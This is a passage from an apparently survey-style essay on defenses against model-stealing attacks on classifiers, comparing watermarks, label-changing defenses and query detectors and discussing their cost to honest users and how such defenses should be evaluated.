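Independent tests of DAWN's watermark have had mixed results. *Customized Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Label Distribution Perturbation* (2022) found that it was one of only two watermarks to survive one common type of removal, but that another type weakened it. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested DAWN against ordinary model stealing and several attacks designed to defeat defenses. When the thief used only labels, clones of a CIFAR-10 classifier repeated 47% to 49% of the recorded wrong labels. This is close to the maximum, because the researchers assumed that half of the recorded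 queries came from honest users, and a clone isn't trained on the wrong labels those users receive. DAWN avoids this dilution by keeping a separate list of wrong labels for each account.

The most damaging attack in their tests cut the figure to 6.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.24% on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Compared with an ordinary theft, the clone's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 but by 5.5 points on CUB-200. Label-only theft appears as a separate attack in the results, so the thief in this one probably saw the full probabilities.

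Other watermarks have similar trouble. The survey *SoK* (2021) tested many schemes against a common set of removal attacks and found none robust in practice, although no single attack removed them all. Xiao and colleagues developed a removal method that cut the success rates of four other schemes by at least 88.79%, usually with little loss of accuracy. Their own watermark still worked at least 70.15% of the time after the same attack. They did not test DAWN. *T2S* (2026) reports better detection rates with another new method but describes keeping a watermark in a stolen model as "quite challenging".

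### Watermarks built into the model

Many other schemes avoid DAWN's rate problem by building the watermark into the owner's model. The model then gives odd answers only to secret trigger inputs that honest customers almost never send, so the owner doesn't need to add more of them when thieves use fewer queries. Honest users may still get worse answers if the added training makes the model less accurate. Xiao and colleagues found that three of the four schemes they attacked lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, one by 1.5 points and two by more than 10. The loss in accuracy seems to depend heavily on the training setup. Xu and colleagues measured 90.1% accuracy for one of the two worst schemes, compared with 90.7% for DAWN.

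Thieves don't send the trigger inputs either, so the watermark has to reach the clone through the answers to other queries. A service that returns probabilities can do this by slightly raising the probability of the owner's chosen class whenever an image resembles a trigger. A service that returns only labels can't make such small changes. Xu and colleagues use information theory to argue that the labels needed for the task already take up all the information a label-only answer can carry, so adding a watermark must cause some errors.

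Their experiments only partly fit this argument. When the thief used labels alone, the success rate of a scheme called EWE fell from 39.9% to 8.9% on CIFAR-10, but the success rate of another scheme, MEA-Defender, rose from 69.4% to 97.6% on the bird photographs.

Xu and colleagues' own defense deliberately returns some wrong labels. The more closely a query resembles one of the triggers, the more likely the defense is to switch its label to the class the owner chose. Label-only clones of the bird classifier then gave the watermark's answer 46.4% of the time. They were also only 36.5% accurate, about 14 points below the roughly 50% under the other schemes. The service itself was 80.1% accurate, so honest users lost a little over 2 points relative to the three services with built-in watermarks, which reached 82.4% to 82.7%.

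That is a far better tradeoff than flipping labels at random, but it depends on the thief's images resembling the triggers more often than honest users' images do. When a thief who saw only labels copied the CIFAR-10 classifier using its original training images instead of unrelated ones, the clone's accuracy rose from 81.6% to 89.1%, and the watermark's success rate fell from 47.8% to 22.2%.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *HoneypotNet*, go further and try to sabotage the clone. They replace the last layer of the owner's network with one that gives nearly the same answers but passes a hidden weakness to any clone trained on them. Adding a small patch to an image then makes the clone answer with a class the owner has chosen. The owner finds the patch and trains the layer by repeatedly simulating a theft on a stand-in clone. If a suspect model gives the chosen class for patched images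 much more often than chance would explain, this is evidence of copying. The owner can also use the patch to make the clone fail on demand, which would harm the clone's customers as well as the thief.

In tests with 30,000 queries, the patch worked on 57% to 92% of images. When the thief used only labels, its success rate was 79% to 92% across four datasets. Those label-only clones lost 1.2 to 2.6 points of accuracy, so *HoneypotNet*, like DAWN, slows copying very little. The planted weakness remained after one attempt to remove it from a CIFAR-10 clone, but the removal methods that Xiao and colleagues later found effective against other schemes might work better.

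### Proof and prevention in language models

A defense can leave proof of theft without making the clone worse, or the reverse, so Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) score the two results separately in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* Their benchmark covers language models that return text, which an owner can watermark by hiding a statistical pattern in the choice of words. They trained 7-billion-parameter clones on 1,000 answers from a 72-billion-parameter model, using three attacks and three watermarking methods.

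The watermarks did nothing to prevent copying. Clones trained on watermarked answers were between 0.30 points less accurate and 0.69 points more accurate than clones trained on ordinary answers. The watermarks also often failed to prove theft. One method produced no signal under two of the three attacks and almost none under the third.

Another method, called Radioactivity, reports the probability of seeing a pattern this strong by chance. Under one attack, the probability was 0.18 for the marked clone and 0.03 for the unmarked one, so the unmarked clone looked more suspicious. Under another, it was about 3 × 10^−8 for both clones, so a judge who relied on it would have found a watermark in a model trained on answers that never contained one.

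## Do copying queries look different from honest ones?

Changing the labels only on suspicious queries can spare honest users if a thief's queries look different from a customer's, but not otherwise. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Some build defenses that rely on the difference, while others argue that a sensible thief would send the same kind of inputs as everyone else.

### The evidence for a difference

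Kariyappa and Qureshi claim that existing attacks "invariably" send out-of-distribution queries, because attackers lack data like the owner's. *D-ADD* adds that an attacker with plenty of such data could train a model without stealing one. But this argument leaves out the cost of labels. Someone with 45,000 unlabeled photographs can't train a classifier until they are labeled, and the service would label them for $4.50.

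The detector in *D-ADD* relies on a weaker assumption. It can still work if some attack queries look ordinary, as long as honest queries as a group resemble the training data more closely than attack queries do, and the network's features reflect this difference.

The most direct evidence is the CIFAR-10 test mentioned earlier, in which Kariyappa and Qureshi found the classifier more confident about honest queries than about attack queries. They used CIFAR-10 test images as the honest queries, and CIFAR-100 photographs and synthetic images as the two kinds of attack queries. *D-ADD* later compared CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images in a similar way. Given one random image from each set, the classifier was more confident about the CIFAR-10 image 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a clothing classifier attacked with pictures of digits, the figure was only 60%.

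*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) reports better results from a second network used only to tell the two kinds of query apart. It was trained on the classifier's own training images as examples of honest queries and 90,000 ImageNet photographs as examples of attack queries. The table shows its results on new images from the same sources.

| Classifier | Attack queries caught | Honest queries let through |
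|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% |
| Birds | 93% | 93% |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 63% | 56% |

Detection works well for narrow tasks such as reading traffic signs but fails for Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, because ImageNet contains many similar objects. The detector flags 44% of honest Caltech-256 queries, and the paper describes it as unsuitable for deployment. Older detectors set to let through 95% of those honest queries caught at most 13% of attack queries.

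The detector did about as well against photographs from OpenImages, a public collection it had not seen in training. That is a fairly mild test, since OpenImages and ImageNet are both broad collections of ordinary photographs. *SAME* (2023) warns that detectors trained on sample outliers do poorly when attack queries differ greatly from those samples.

Unrelated images also produce worse clones when the thief sees only labels instead of full probabilities. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, a clone of the bird classifier reached 54.8% accuracy with full probabilities but 18.0% with labels. The Caltech-256 clone fell from 68.5% to 41.9%, while the traffic-sign clone lost less than a percentage point. A thief who sees only labels therefore often has good reason to look for better images, which are harder to detect.

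### Clones built from ordinary images

Oliynyk and colleagues tested what such a thief could achieve by attacking three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels. They used 180 attack configurations against each classifier and between 1,000 and 45,000 queries. The configurations differed in the clone's design, the source and number of images, and how the attacker chose which images to send. The images came from the classifiers' own training set, from CINIC-10 (a public collection with the same ten classes) or from an image generator.

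The first section gave detailed results for one of these classifiers. The table compares all three at 45,000 queries, using the same clone design for each.

| Accuracy of the original | Clone from its training images | Clone from similar real images | Clone from generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.8% | 95.3% | 87.6% | 78.9% |
| 93.6% | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| 97.1% | 95.4% | 91.4% | 73.8% |

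The similar images matter most here, because a customer might well send them. Clones trained on similar images were 83% to 86% accurate after 10,000 queries, which cost a dollar. The label-only attacks mentioned earlier, which used unrelated images, needed 30,000 queries to reach 80% to 83%. This kind of theft was also more rewarding when the service was more accurate, probably because the thief got more accurate labels.

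Research on model stealing has paid little attention to attackers whose images resemble the classifier's training data. Among 44 papers on stealing image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues found that 18% used similar images and 49% used unrelated ones. They consider attacks with similar images potentially the most threatening, because such images are easy to collect. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* also argues that attackers can easily get similar data, whether images or other kinds, from public datasets, search engines and data vendors. This is more convincing for photographs of dogs than for scans of a rare disease, so the assumption that attackers lack data may hold only in some fields.

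Oliynyk and colleagues argue that, in most settings, a monitor should not flag any of their three kinds of image, because customers send similar ones and would suffer from the false alarms. They base this argument on what an owner could accept, and did not run a detector to measure detection rates.

Their results suggest that a confidence threshold would probably let most of the generated images through. The three classifiers gave the intended label to between 88% and 97% of these images. Clones trained on generated images scored at least 93% on new generated images but at most 79% on real ones. The generated images were therefore easier to classify than real photographs, and classifiers are usually confident about easy images. A detector that looks for signs of synthetic images, like the one in *Model-Guardian*, might still catch them.

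The CINIC-10 images were harder to classify than CIFAR-10's, so a threshold would probably flag some of them, but it would flag the same share of an honest customer's photographs from that source. Judging whole accounts doesn't solve this, since a series of such photographs looks the same whoever sends it. An attacker who picked only images near the decision boundary would be easier to spot, but the clones in the table didn't depend on doing this.

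### A defense that treats every query alike

Cheng and colleagues accept this criticism and don't try to tell attackers from customers. They point out that many models learn from large public datasets and that attackers may have equally broad data. Their defense, MISLEADER, replaces the owner's model with a new one that should agree with the original on normal images and be hard to copy.

The owner first makes altered copies of the training images by cropping, flipping, distorting and recoloring them. These copies stand in for the attacker's queries. Next, the owner trains a simulated clone for a few steps to imitate the new model's answers to the altered images. The owner then adjusts the new model to reduce

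(misfit between the new model and the original on training images) − λ · (misfit between the simulated clone and the new model on altered images).

The second term rewards the new model for answers that the clone fails to reproduce, and λ sets that term's weight. The clone then trains again, and the two models keep alternating. The first term also uses the correct labels, so the new model can fix some of the original's mistakes.

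The owner trains three networks of different designs this way and averages their probabilities to answer each query. Cheng and colleagues found that a clone copied a single network best when the two had the same design. An attacker copying a mixture has no single design to match.

MISLEADER tests its defense against an attacker who sees only labels, using the generated-image attack by Sanyal and colleagues with 8 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 10 million on CIFAR-100. A different attack, also with generated images, used the full probabilities. The table shows the best of three clone designs before and after the defense.

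| Dataset | Accuracy for honest users | Best clone from probabilities | Best clone from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% → 95.5% | 87.4% → 40.7% | 84.7% → 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.7% → 78.2% | 58.7% → 15.3% | 72.6% → 55.8% |

Honest users gain a little accuracy. Cheng and colleagues credit this to combining several networks, which an owner could also do without the defense. The owner has to run three networks for every query, and Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the new labels differ from the original ones.

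The defense is much weaker when the attacker uses only labels. On CIFAR-10, the best clone loses 47 points when the attacker uses probabilities and 14 when the attacker uses only labels. A 14-point loss with no drop in the classifier's own accuracy would still be far better than anything random flipping can achieve.

But the attacker in these label-only tests sent generated images, so the results don't show that MISLEADER works against thieves with ordinary ones. Cheng and colleagues also tested MISLEADER against KnockoffNets, using real images that they describe as similar to the training data. The clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.4% to 54.9%. However, their figures for an older defense in the same comparison are identical to those that *D-ADD* lists for thieves who send unrelated images and see full probabilities, so the MISLEADER test probably used similar conditions.

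MISLEADER has therefore not been tested against a thief who sees only labels and has real images similar to customers' images, and there is reason to expect it to fail. It has to label customers' images correctly, and it does so for 95.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images. A thief who sends similar images gets equally good labels and can train a copy on them. A later section discusses whether any defense can avoid this.

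When an attacker's data match the honest users' data, none of the paper's theorems guarantees a minimum error for the clone. One theorem covers this case, but it only limits how much the training objective measured on a sample can differ from its true value.

### Honest users with unusual inputs

Even when thieves send unusual inputs, some honest users send them too. For example, a clinic might buy a new scanner, a patient might have a rare disease, or a shop might start selling products that didn't exist when the owner trained the model.

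Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 2%, just above the rate *Model-Guardian* reports. If the service receives 100,000 honest queries, it gives misleading answers to about 2,000 of them. If half of those answers go to an unusual 5% of users, who send 5% of the queries, that group gets misleading answers to about 20% of its queries.

| Honest users | Queries | Misled | Share misled |
|---|---|---|---|
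| Ordinary | 95,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Unusual | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |

One in five answers to the unusual group is deliberately wrong, in addition to the model's own mistakes. A test with only ordinary images would not show this, because the false-alarm rate on those images is about 1%. If the unusual group grew to 20% of users, the server would give deliberately wrong answers to about 4,800 honest queries, even if the detector stayed the same.

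Honest users can also receive most of the misleading labels. If 1,000 attack queries arrived alongside the 100,000 honest ones, and the detector flagged 97% of the attack queries and 2% of the honest ones, the server would return misleading labels for 970 attack queries and 2,000 honest ones.

*Model-Guardian* limits the harm from false alarms by distorting the probabilities without changing how the classes rank, so a wrongly flagged customer still gets the right label. A service that returns only labels can't do this because it has no probabilities to distort.

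These false alarms can deprive honest users of correct labels, even though a model is often wrong about inputs that look strange to it. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared seven detectors on corrupted photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly and on images of objects outside the classifier's classes. The detectors tended to score the correctly labeled photographs as even more foreign than the unknown objects. They scored artistic renditions of familiar objects about the same as the unknown objects. A defense that gave wrong answers to queries that scored as foreign would have replaced many correct labels.

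A detector's threshold can give far more false alarms when the data comes from a new source. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) tested this with detectors of computer-generated chest X-rays. It set a threshold to give 5% false alarms on X-rays from one collection, then applied it to 957 genuine X-rays from another. The detector flagged 568 of them, or 59.4%. A version built on a medical image model flagged 15.9%, about three times the intended rate. These detectors don't look for theft, but an owner who treated signs of image generation as signs of theft could run into the same problem.

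Smaller differences matter too. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a detector calibrated on training data produced 1.94 times the intended rate of false alarms on test data. In the example above, that would raise the number of misled honest queries from 2,000 to almost 3,900. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) tested detectors of abnormal tissue on three sets of scans from healthy people and found widely different false-alarm rates, which it attributes to differences in scanning methods or in the people scanned.

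When the inputs describe people, the unusual group may be an ethnic minority or another small group. *FairOD* (2020) warns that outlier detectors can flag members of such groups just because there are few of them in the data. It proposes a detector that flags different groups at similar rates. To use it, an owner has to know which groups to protect, and may not have included a new camera model or a rare disease.

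### False alarms in tests of theft detectors

None of these measurements comes from a model-stealing detector, and nobody seems to have published how often such a detector raises false alarms under natural shifts when its threshold stays fixed. The closest evidence comes from *D-ADD*, which resets the threshold for each new source of honest images so that 95% of them get through. Because this holds the false-alarm rate at 5%, the effect of the shift appears as missed attacks.

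A plain confidence threshold missed many more attack queries when honest users' images came from a different source than the training data. For a digit classifier, the share of attack queries that got through rose from 5% when honest users sent digits from the collection used in training to 57% when they sent digits from another collection. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the share rose from 34% to 58% when the honest photographs came from a different source. The detector that *D-ADD* proposes did far better, as described earlier, but an owner who kept the original threshold would get more false alarms after such a shift, and the paper doesn't report how many.

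*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tested another kind of unusual customer, who sends inputs from classes that the model never learned. A driver-assistance company, for example, might send traffic signs that were missing from the training set. The paper's detector, VarDetect, compares the features of an account's latest 100 queries with those of the training data and raises an alarm if the distance between the two exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.25 was enough to admit ordinary customers, but admitting the unusual ones required 0.5. VarDetect still caught all three kinds of attack in the test at the higher threshold.

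This is encouraging for detectors that judge whole accounts, but the attackers sent general photographs, noise or altered images, and none sent a large set of real images from the service's own domain. A false alarm would also do the unusual customers little harm on the new signs, since the model had no correct label for those signs. It would hurt these customers mainly by spoiling the answers to their other queries.

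Pal and colleagues expect some false alarms when customers' data change over time. They suggest having a security team review the alarms and retrain the detector on the wrongly flagged customer's inputs. This is safer than misleading the customer automatically, but the reviewers have to be able to recognize an honest account. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* finds that a detector that updates itself without review can mistake outliers for normal inputs and then learn from them. With some methods, the problem worsens abruptly once outliers exceed a certain share of the inputs. A patient thief might exploit this by sending enough unrelated images that the detector treats them as normal.

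### How an owner could settle the matter

An owner could measure false alarms on real traffic without misleading anyone. The server would return the model's own labels and keep a private record of the queries that the detector would have flagged. The owner would set the threshold in advance and keep it fixed for several months, so that new cameras, new customers and changed markets could appear. The owner could limit the study to customers whose identity and business they had checked, to avoid counting thieves as honest users.

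Human experts would then label a random sample of the queries, plus extra queries from those the detector flagged and from small groups of customers. Their labels would show how often the detector flags each group and how many correct answers the defense would have replaced. Measuring a rate of 20% to within two percentage points takes about 1,500 queries from the group. It takes more if the queries come from only a few accounts, because one customer's images tend to resemble each other.

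The owner would also have to test the same detector, at the same threshold, against realistic copying attempts. Staff could open test accounts, send unrelated images, generated images and real images from the service's own domain, and train clones on the labels the defense would have returned. If the detector flagged the real images about as often as customers' queries, the assumption that copying queries look different would fail for thieves who can get such images, and no choice of threshold would fix that. If it flagged them far more often, and the clones were poor, detection would deserve more trust than its critics give it.

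We would still need to find out how many thieves have suitable data. Accounts that the owner has banned for copying would give some idea of what real thieves send. But they would make the detector look better than it is, because thieves who sent ordinary images are the least likely to have been caught.

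## What the same accuracy loss buys under each defense

Most of the figures so far come from separate experiments, each with its own model, attacker and query budget. A few studies test several defenses in one setup, which shows how much each defense hurts thieves when honest users lose the same amount of accuracy. Most of these studies cover services that return probabilities, and the defenses can rank differently when a service returns only labels.

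### Four defenses on a hate-speech detector

In *Model Privacy*, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) tested four defenses on the hate-speech detector described earlier, which returned the probability that a comment was toxic. The attacker sent the detector 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 comments, either from the detector's own dataset or from another hate-speech collection. The attacker then used a ready-made language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers, and trained a small network to predict the detector's answers from those numbers.

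As in their theory, they compared defenses that change the answers by the same amount on average.

| Defense | Answers it changes | Effect on the top label | Damage to the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffling | A random share | Flips about half of that share | Small |
| Deceptive Perturbation | Confident answers, which become less confident | None | Small |
| Adaptive Misinformation | Answers near 50% | Can flip it | Limited, especially with many queries or comments like the training data |
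| Misleading Shift | All answers, toward the more common class | Flips it near the boundary | Large |

If a query and a human label each cost one cent, the labels used to train the detector cost over $1,000, but with no defense a thief could get 90% of its performance for $10. Using comments from the other collection raised this to about $50.

Only Misleading Shift did much damage, cutting the clone's F1 score to nearly zero. The F1 score combines the share of toxic comments that a detector catches with the share of flagged comments that are actually toxic. The clone's score was so low because it called nearly every comment normal. If 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, a detector that calls them all normal is 90% accurate but has an F1 score of zero.

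The F1 score can also fall for honest users. In the earlier example, the shift lowered the service's accuracy from 96% to 94.4%, but its F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.65. Wang and colleagues compare the clone with the unprotected detector, not with the defended service, so their results don't show how much of the clone's loss honest users share.

The defense may also do much less damage to a clone when the service returns only labels. Suppose the detector gives a comment a 99% probability of being toxic, and a strong shift (δ = 4) lowers the returned figure to 64%. A clone trained on such figures may be slightly less sure about similar comments and put many of them below 50%. But the top label is still "toxic", so the shift on this comment doesn't affect a thief who sees only labels.

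A thief who sees probabilities could undo the shift. With δ = 4, an original probability of 50% becomes 1.8%, so treating everything above 1.8% as toxic restores the detector's original labels. A small set of correctly labeled comments could help the thief find roughly the right cutoff. The attackers in the experiment used the answers without correcting them.

How many labels a shift changes depends on the model's confidence. Ullah and Khojasteh measured the gap between the top two classes in several image classifiers. The top class was less than 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up for 13.4% of CIFAR-100 images, but only 2.4% of CIFAR-10 images. A label-only Misleading Shift with δ = 1 could change the labels of only those images, and only where the top class was less than 2.7 times as likely as the class the shift favored.

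### Image defenses at equal accuracy cost

*How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) compared defenses of image classifiers at the same accuracy loss for honest users. The thief sent the classifier ImageNet photographs whose classes overlapped with the classifier's own, and trained a clone on the full probabilities it returned.

Their own defense, gradient redirection, uses a stand-in clone to predict how an answer would affect the thief's training. For each query, it changes the answer's probabilities, within a fixed limit, to push the clone's parameters as far as possible in a chosen direction. The direction is the same for every query, so the pushes add up instead of canceling.

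The table shows how much accuracy the clone lost when honest users lost one or five points. Random blending mixes each answer with a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, cost 1 | CIFAR-10, cost 5 | CIFAR-100, cost 1 | CIFAR-100, cost 5 | Birds, cost 1 | Birds, cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random blending | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 15.7 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 1.4 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 11.1 | 13.5 | 26.5 |
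| Prediction Poisoning | 3.6 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 13.7 | 9.3 | 15.7 |
| Gradient redirection | 7.4 | 14.4 | 7.9 | 17.5 | 13.8 | 20.4 |

On CIFAR-10, when honest users lost five points of accuracy, the thief lost nine times as much under gradient redirection as under random blending. But the ranking depends on the task and on how much accuracy the owner will give up. On birds, Adaptive Misinformation did best at the same five-point loss, and even random blending did well. One likely reason is that the thief had only about 150 photographs per bird species, compared with about 18,000 per CIFAR-10 class, and so had less data to average out the errors.

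Gradient redirection also had an advantage that few real owners would have. The experimenters trained its stand-in clone on the thief's own images, assuming the thief sent them all before getting any answers. A service that answers each query as it arrives would have to train the clone on the queries received so far.

Mazeika and colleagues then tested thieves who kept only the top label, this time with less closely related images. These clones started out less accurate than clones trained on probabilities, but they lost less accuracy as the defense grew stronger. Mazeika and colleagues count this as a success for the defense because the label-only clones were usually worse than the others. For a service that returns only labels, though, the right comparison is with a label-only clone of the undefended model, because much of the label-only clones' disadvantage was there before the defense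 was applied.

### What happens when the thief sees only labels

In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested seven defenses on four image classifiers. The thief queried each classifier with either 50,000 general photographs or synthetic images derived from 1,000 real ones. Six of the defenses never change the top class, and against those six, clones trained only on the top-class labels were exactly as accurate as with no defense.

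Some of the six defenses made the probabilities less useful to a thief than the labels. Under the most aggressive one, a clone of the bird classifier reached 32.1% accuracy when the thief trained it on the returned probabilities and 49.1% when the thief used only the labels. For CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues conclude that no defense works well if it must leave the top class unchanged.

Adaptive Misinformation was the only defense in the comparison that changed labels. The table shows what happened to label-only clones.

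| Classifier | Honest users' loss | Clone from general photographs | Clone from synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 1.5 points | 72.5% → 67.2% | 29.9% → 22.0% |
| Birds | 1.0 point | 49.1% → 27.3% | 11.5% → 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 points | 55.5% → 52.8% | 22.6% → 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3 points | 83.5% → 80.3% | 62.6% → 53.7% |

For each point of accuracy that honest users lost, clones trained on general photographs lost from 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 to 22 on birds, well above the one-for-one break-even rate. Clones from the synthetic attack also lost accuracy, although Guo and colleagues had found that the same defense barely affected them. The attacker in Guo and colleagues' tests started from 150 real images instead of 1,000 and got much weaker clones even without a defense, so those clones had less accuracy to lose.

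### When thieves send the same images as customers

The thieves in those tests sent images that a detector had some chance of recognizing. Ullah and Khojasteh tested a thief whose images came from the same source as honest users' images. Their defense, ADS-C, limits its distortion so that no label changes, so it doesn't affect a thief who uses only the labels. But they also tried versions that change labels, and measured how much protection the changes gave.

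In one version, the server removed the limit on distortion for a random 10% of inputs. It chose these inputs once, so the same inputs always got the full distortion, which changed most of their labels. On CIFAR-100, honest users lost 6.4 points of accuracy, and the label-only clone's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 38.5%. On CIFAR-10, honest users lost 7.9 points, and the clone fell from 81.6% to 73.1%. The clone therefore lost 1.3 points for each point honest users lost on CIFAR-100, and 1.1 on CIFAR-10.

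The rate got worse as the server removed the limit for more inputs. At 70% of inputs, it was 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 0.97 on CIFAR-10. The clones learned the wrong labels instead of averaging them out, which is an improvement on random flipping, but the thief still lost only about as much accuracy as the honest users did.

A version with a smaller accuracy loss changed labels only where the top two classes were nearly tied. Honest users lost 0.30 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.16 on CIFAR-10, and the label-only clones were as accurate as before, within the normal variation between training runs. This fits the earlier finding that changing labels near the boundary barely weakens clones trained on ordinary images.

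Together, these experiments suggest that changing labels gives good protection for little loss of accuracy to honest users mainly when the thief's queries differ from honest ones. The models and budgets differ too much to treat this as a general rule, and none of these label-only tests used bisection or similar attacks that need precise answers near the decision boundary.

### Why one query budget is not enough

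A chart of clone accuracy against honest users' accuracy is usually drawn for a fixed number of queries. It shows how much worse the clone is with that many queries, but a thief wants to know how many more would make up the difference.

In Tang and colleagues' test, Adaptive Misinformation lowered the CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy by 3.2 points at 50,000 queries. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments with similar real images, doubling the number of queries added roughly two points at this stage. If the defended clone improved at the same rate, about 150,000 queries would close the gap, and the extra 100,000 would cost $10 at Amazon's price. No number of queries would close it if the defended clone had already stopped improving. The published result is compatible with both possibilities, although Tang and colleagues describe a thief with an unlimited query budget.

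In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve attacks at five query budgets on undefended classifiers of ten graphs, including citation and product networks. They recorded how many queries each attack needed for its copy to reach 90% of its best agreement with the original. Agreement usually rose quickly up to the middle budgets and then leveled off. They tested the same attacks against twelve defenses at only one budget, so we can't calculate from the results how many times more queries an attacker would need under each defense. They conclude that stealing such a classifier is easy at medium budgets and that most defenses don't change this.

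A target set at 90% of the agreement where a clone levels off would be a poor way to measure a defense. Suppose a clone levels off at 90% agreement without a defense and at 40% with one. The targets are then 81% and 36%. The defended clone might reach its lower target with fewer queries, so the defense would appear to have helped the thief.

### Attackers who adapt too little or too much

A defense can look stronger than it is when tested only against an attacker who follows a fixed method. Tang and colleagues tried an attacker who sends several slightly altered copies of each image and averages the answers. When the service returned only labels and had no other defense, this raised clone accuracy by about 3 to 6 points but required more queries. They didn't test this attack against Adaptive Misinformation with label-only answers, so the losses in the table above may overstate how well that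 defense works against a careful attacker.

An experiment can also give the attacker too much help. The strongest attack in the comparison estimates the original probabilities from the distorted ones by generating many possible original answers, keeping those that the defense would have turned into the returned answer, and averaging them. Against Adaptive Misinformation, it raised the bird clone's accuracy from 52.1% to 71.6%, slightly above the 71.3% that an attacker got with no defense.

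Checking every possible answer would take too much computing power, so the experimenters drew candidates from near the original answer. A real thief doesn't know which answers are near it. Another recovery method, which trains a network to reverse the distortion without this information, produced a bird clone with only 39.1% accuracy. The 71.6% is better read as what a very well-informed thief might achieve than as what thieves can achieve now.

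### What average accuracy hides

An average can hide a large loss of accuracy on a small group of queries. Suppose a two-class service receives 100,000 honest queries and is 60% accurate on the 5,000 its model is least sure about. A defense changes half of those 5,000 labels, chosen at random, and leaves all the others unchanged.

| Queries | Number | Labels changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
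|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most certain 95% | 95,000 | 0 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Least certain 5% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| All | 100,000 | 2,500 | 95.15% | 94.65% |

Overall accuracy falls by half a point, but it falls by ten points on the group of queries the classifier is least certain about. Customers who send those queries pay for labels that are no more accurate than a coin toss. Customers may also want the most help with these queries, since people can often sort the clear cases themselves.

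Accuracy can also fall by much less than the share of labels changed. In one experiment by Ullah and Khojasteh, a distortion without the ADS-C limit changed 26.1% of the labels on CIFAR-100 images, starting with the least certain ones, but accuracy fell by only 12.2 points.

Average accuracy loss doesn't show whether the same records get wrong labels every time. Suppose a bank checks the same 100 customer records every day, and the service changes 1% of labels. If the service chooses at random each time, each record gets a changed label on about four days a year. If the changes are persistent, one record might get a changed label every day and the other 99 never. The average is the same in both cases, but asking again helps only in the first. Ullah and Khojasteh consider persistent errors arguably better than varying answers, and note that finding them would require access to the original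 model. This protects the owner from thieves, but it also keeps honest customers from finding the errors.

An owner who doesn't want to impose such errors could slow heavy users down instead. For example, *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes computational puzzles that delay customers more as they send more queries.

### What a useful test would report

Anyone testing a label-changing defense should report how often it changes honest users' labels and how much accuracy they lose, both overall and for queries grouped by the model's confidence before the defense changes anything. With 10,000 test images, the least certain 5% are 500 images, which is enough to detect a ten-point loss. The tester should also report whether a repeated query gets the same changed label.

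The experimenters should choose two or three clone accuracies in advance and count the queries a thief needs to reach each one with and without the defense. In the table below, the undefended figures come from Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments with similar real images. The defended figures are invented to show what such a result might look like.

| Clone accuracy | Queries without the defense | Queries with the defense | Slowdown factor |
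|---|---|---|---|
| 82.2% | 5,000 | 7,500 | 1.5 |
| 84.8% | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 |
| 87.3% | 20,000 | More than 200,000 | More than 10 |

This imaginary defense would barely hinder a thief who wanted a rough copy but would seriously hinder one who wanted a good copy. A single number would hide this difference. For example, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* lists the defense success rate, the share of attacks that fail to reach a set accuracy. If the set accuracy were 84.8%, the defense in the table would succeed against a thief with 10,000 queries and fail against the same thief with 30,000.

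The attacker in the test should know how the defense works, but not its secret keys or the original model's answers. They should be able to send ordinary images, stop choosing queries near the boundary, send altered copies, and train the clone in ways that tolerate wrong labels. The best attack may change with the budget, so the experimenters should report the best result at each budget. Liu and colleagues vary one variable at a time in their benchmark of language models to isolate its effect, but measuring a slowdown factor requires varying the defense and the budget together.

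Each result should also come from enough training runs to separate the defense's effect from chance. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, three runs of the same attack on a product network had an average agreement of 67.9% with a standard deviation of 45 points, so a single unlucky run could make a defense seem to succeed or fail.

Finally, the experimenters should steal an undefended model that has been deliberately made only as accurate as the defended service. If clones of the two are equally poor at the same budgets, changing the labels protects the owner no better than deploying a worse model.

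## Can a boundary be hidden without wrong answers to legitimate queries?

In the experiments described so far, no defense did much to hinder thieves who saw only labels and sent the same kind of inputs as customers, unless customers also got wrong labels. According to learning theory, this is because an owner can hide some parts of a decision boundary without harming honest users, but not the parts that honest users' own queries reveal.

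### Correct answers are training data

Suppose a service returns its model's own label for every honest query, and a thief has inputs from the same source as honest users. The server can't mislead the thief without also misleading customers who send the same inputs, so the thief gets unaltered labels to train on. The thief may even be a customer. A hospital that pays for labels on 45,000 scans for its normal work can keep them and later train a clone on them.

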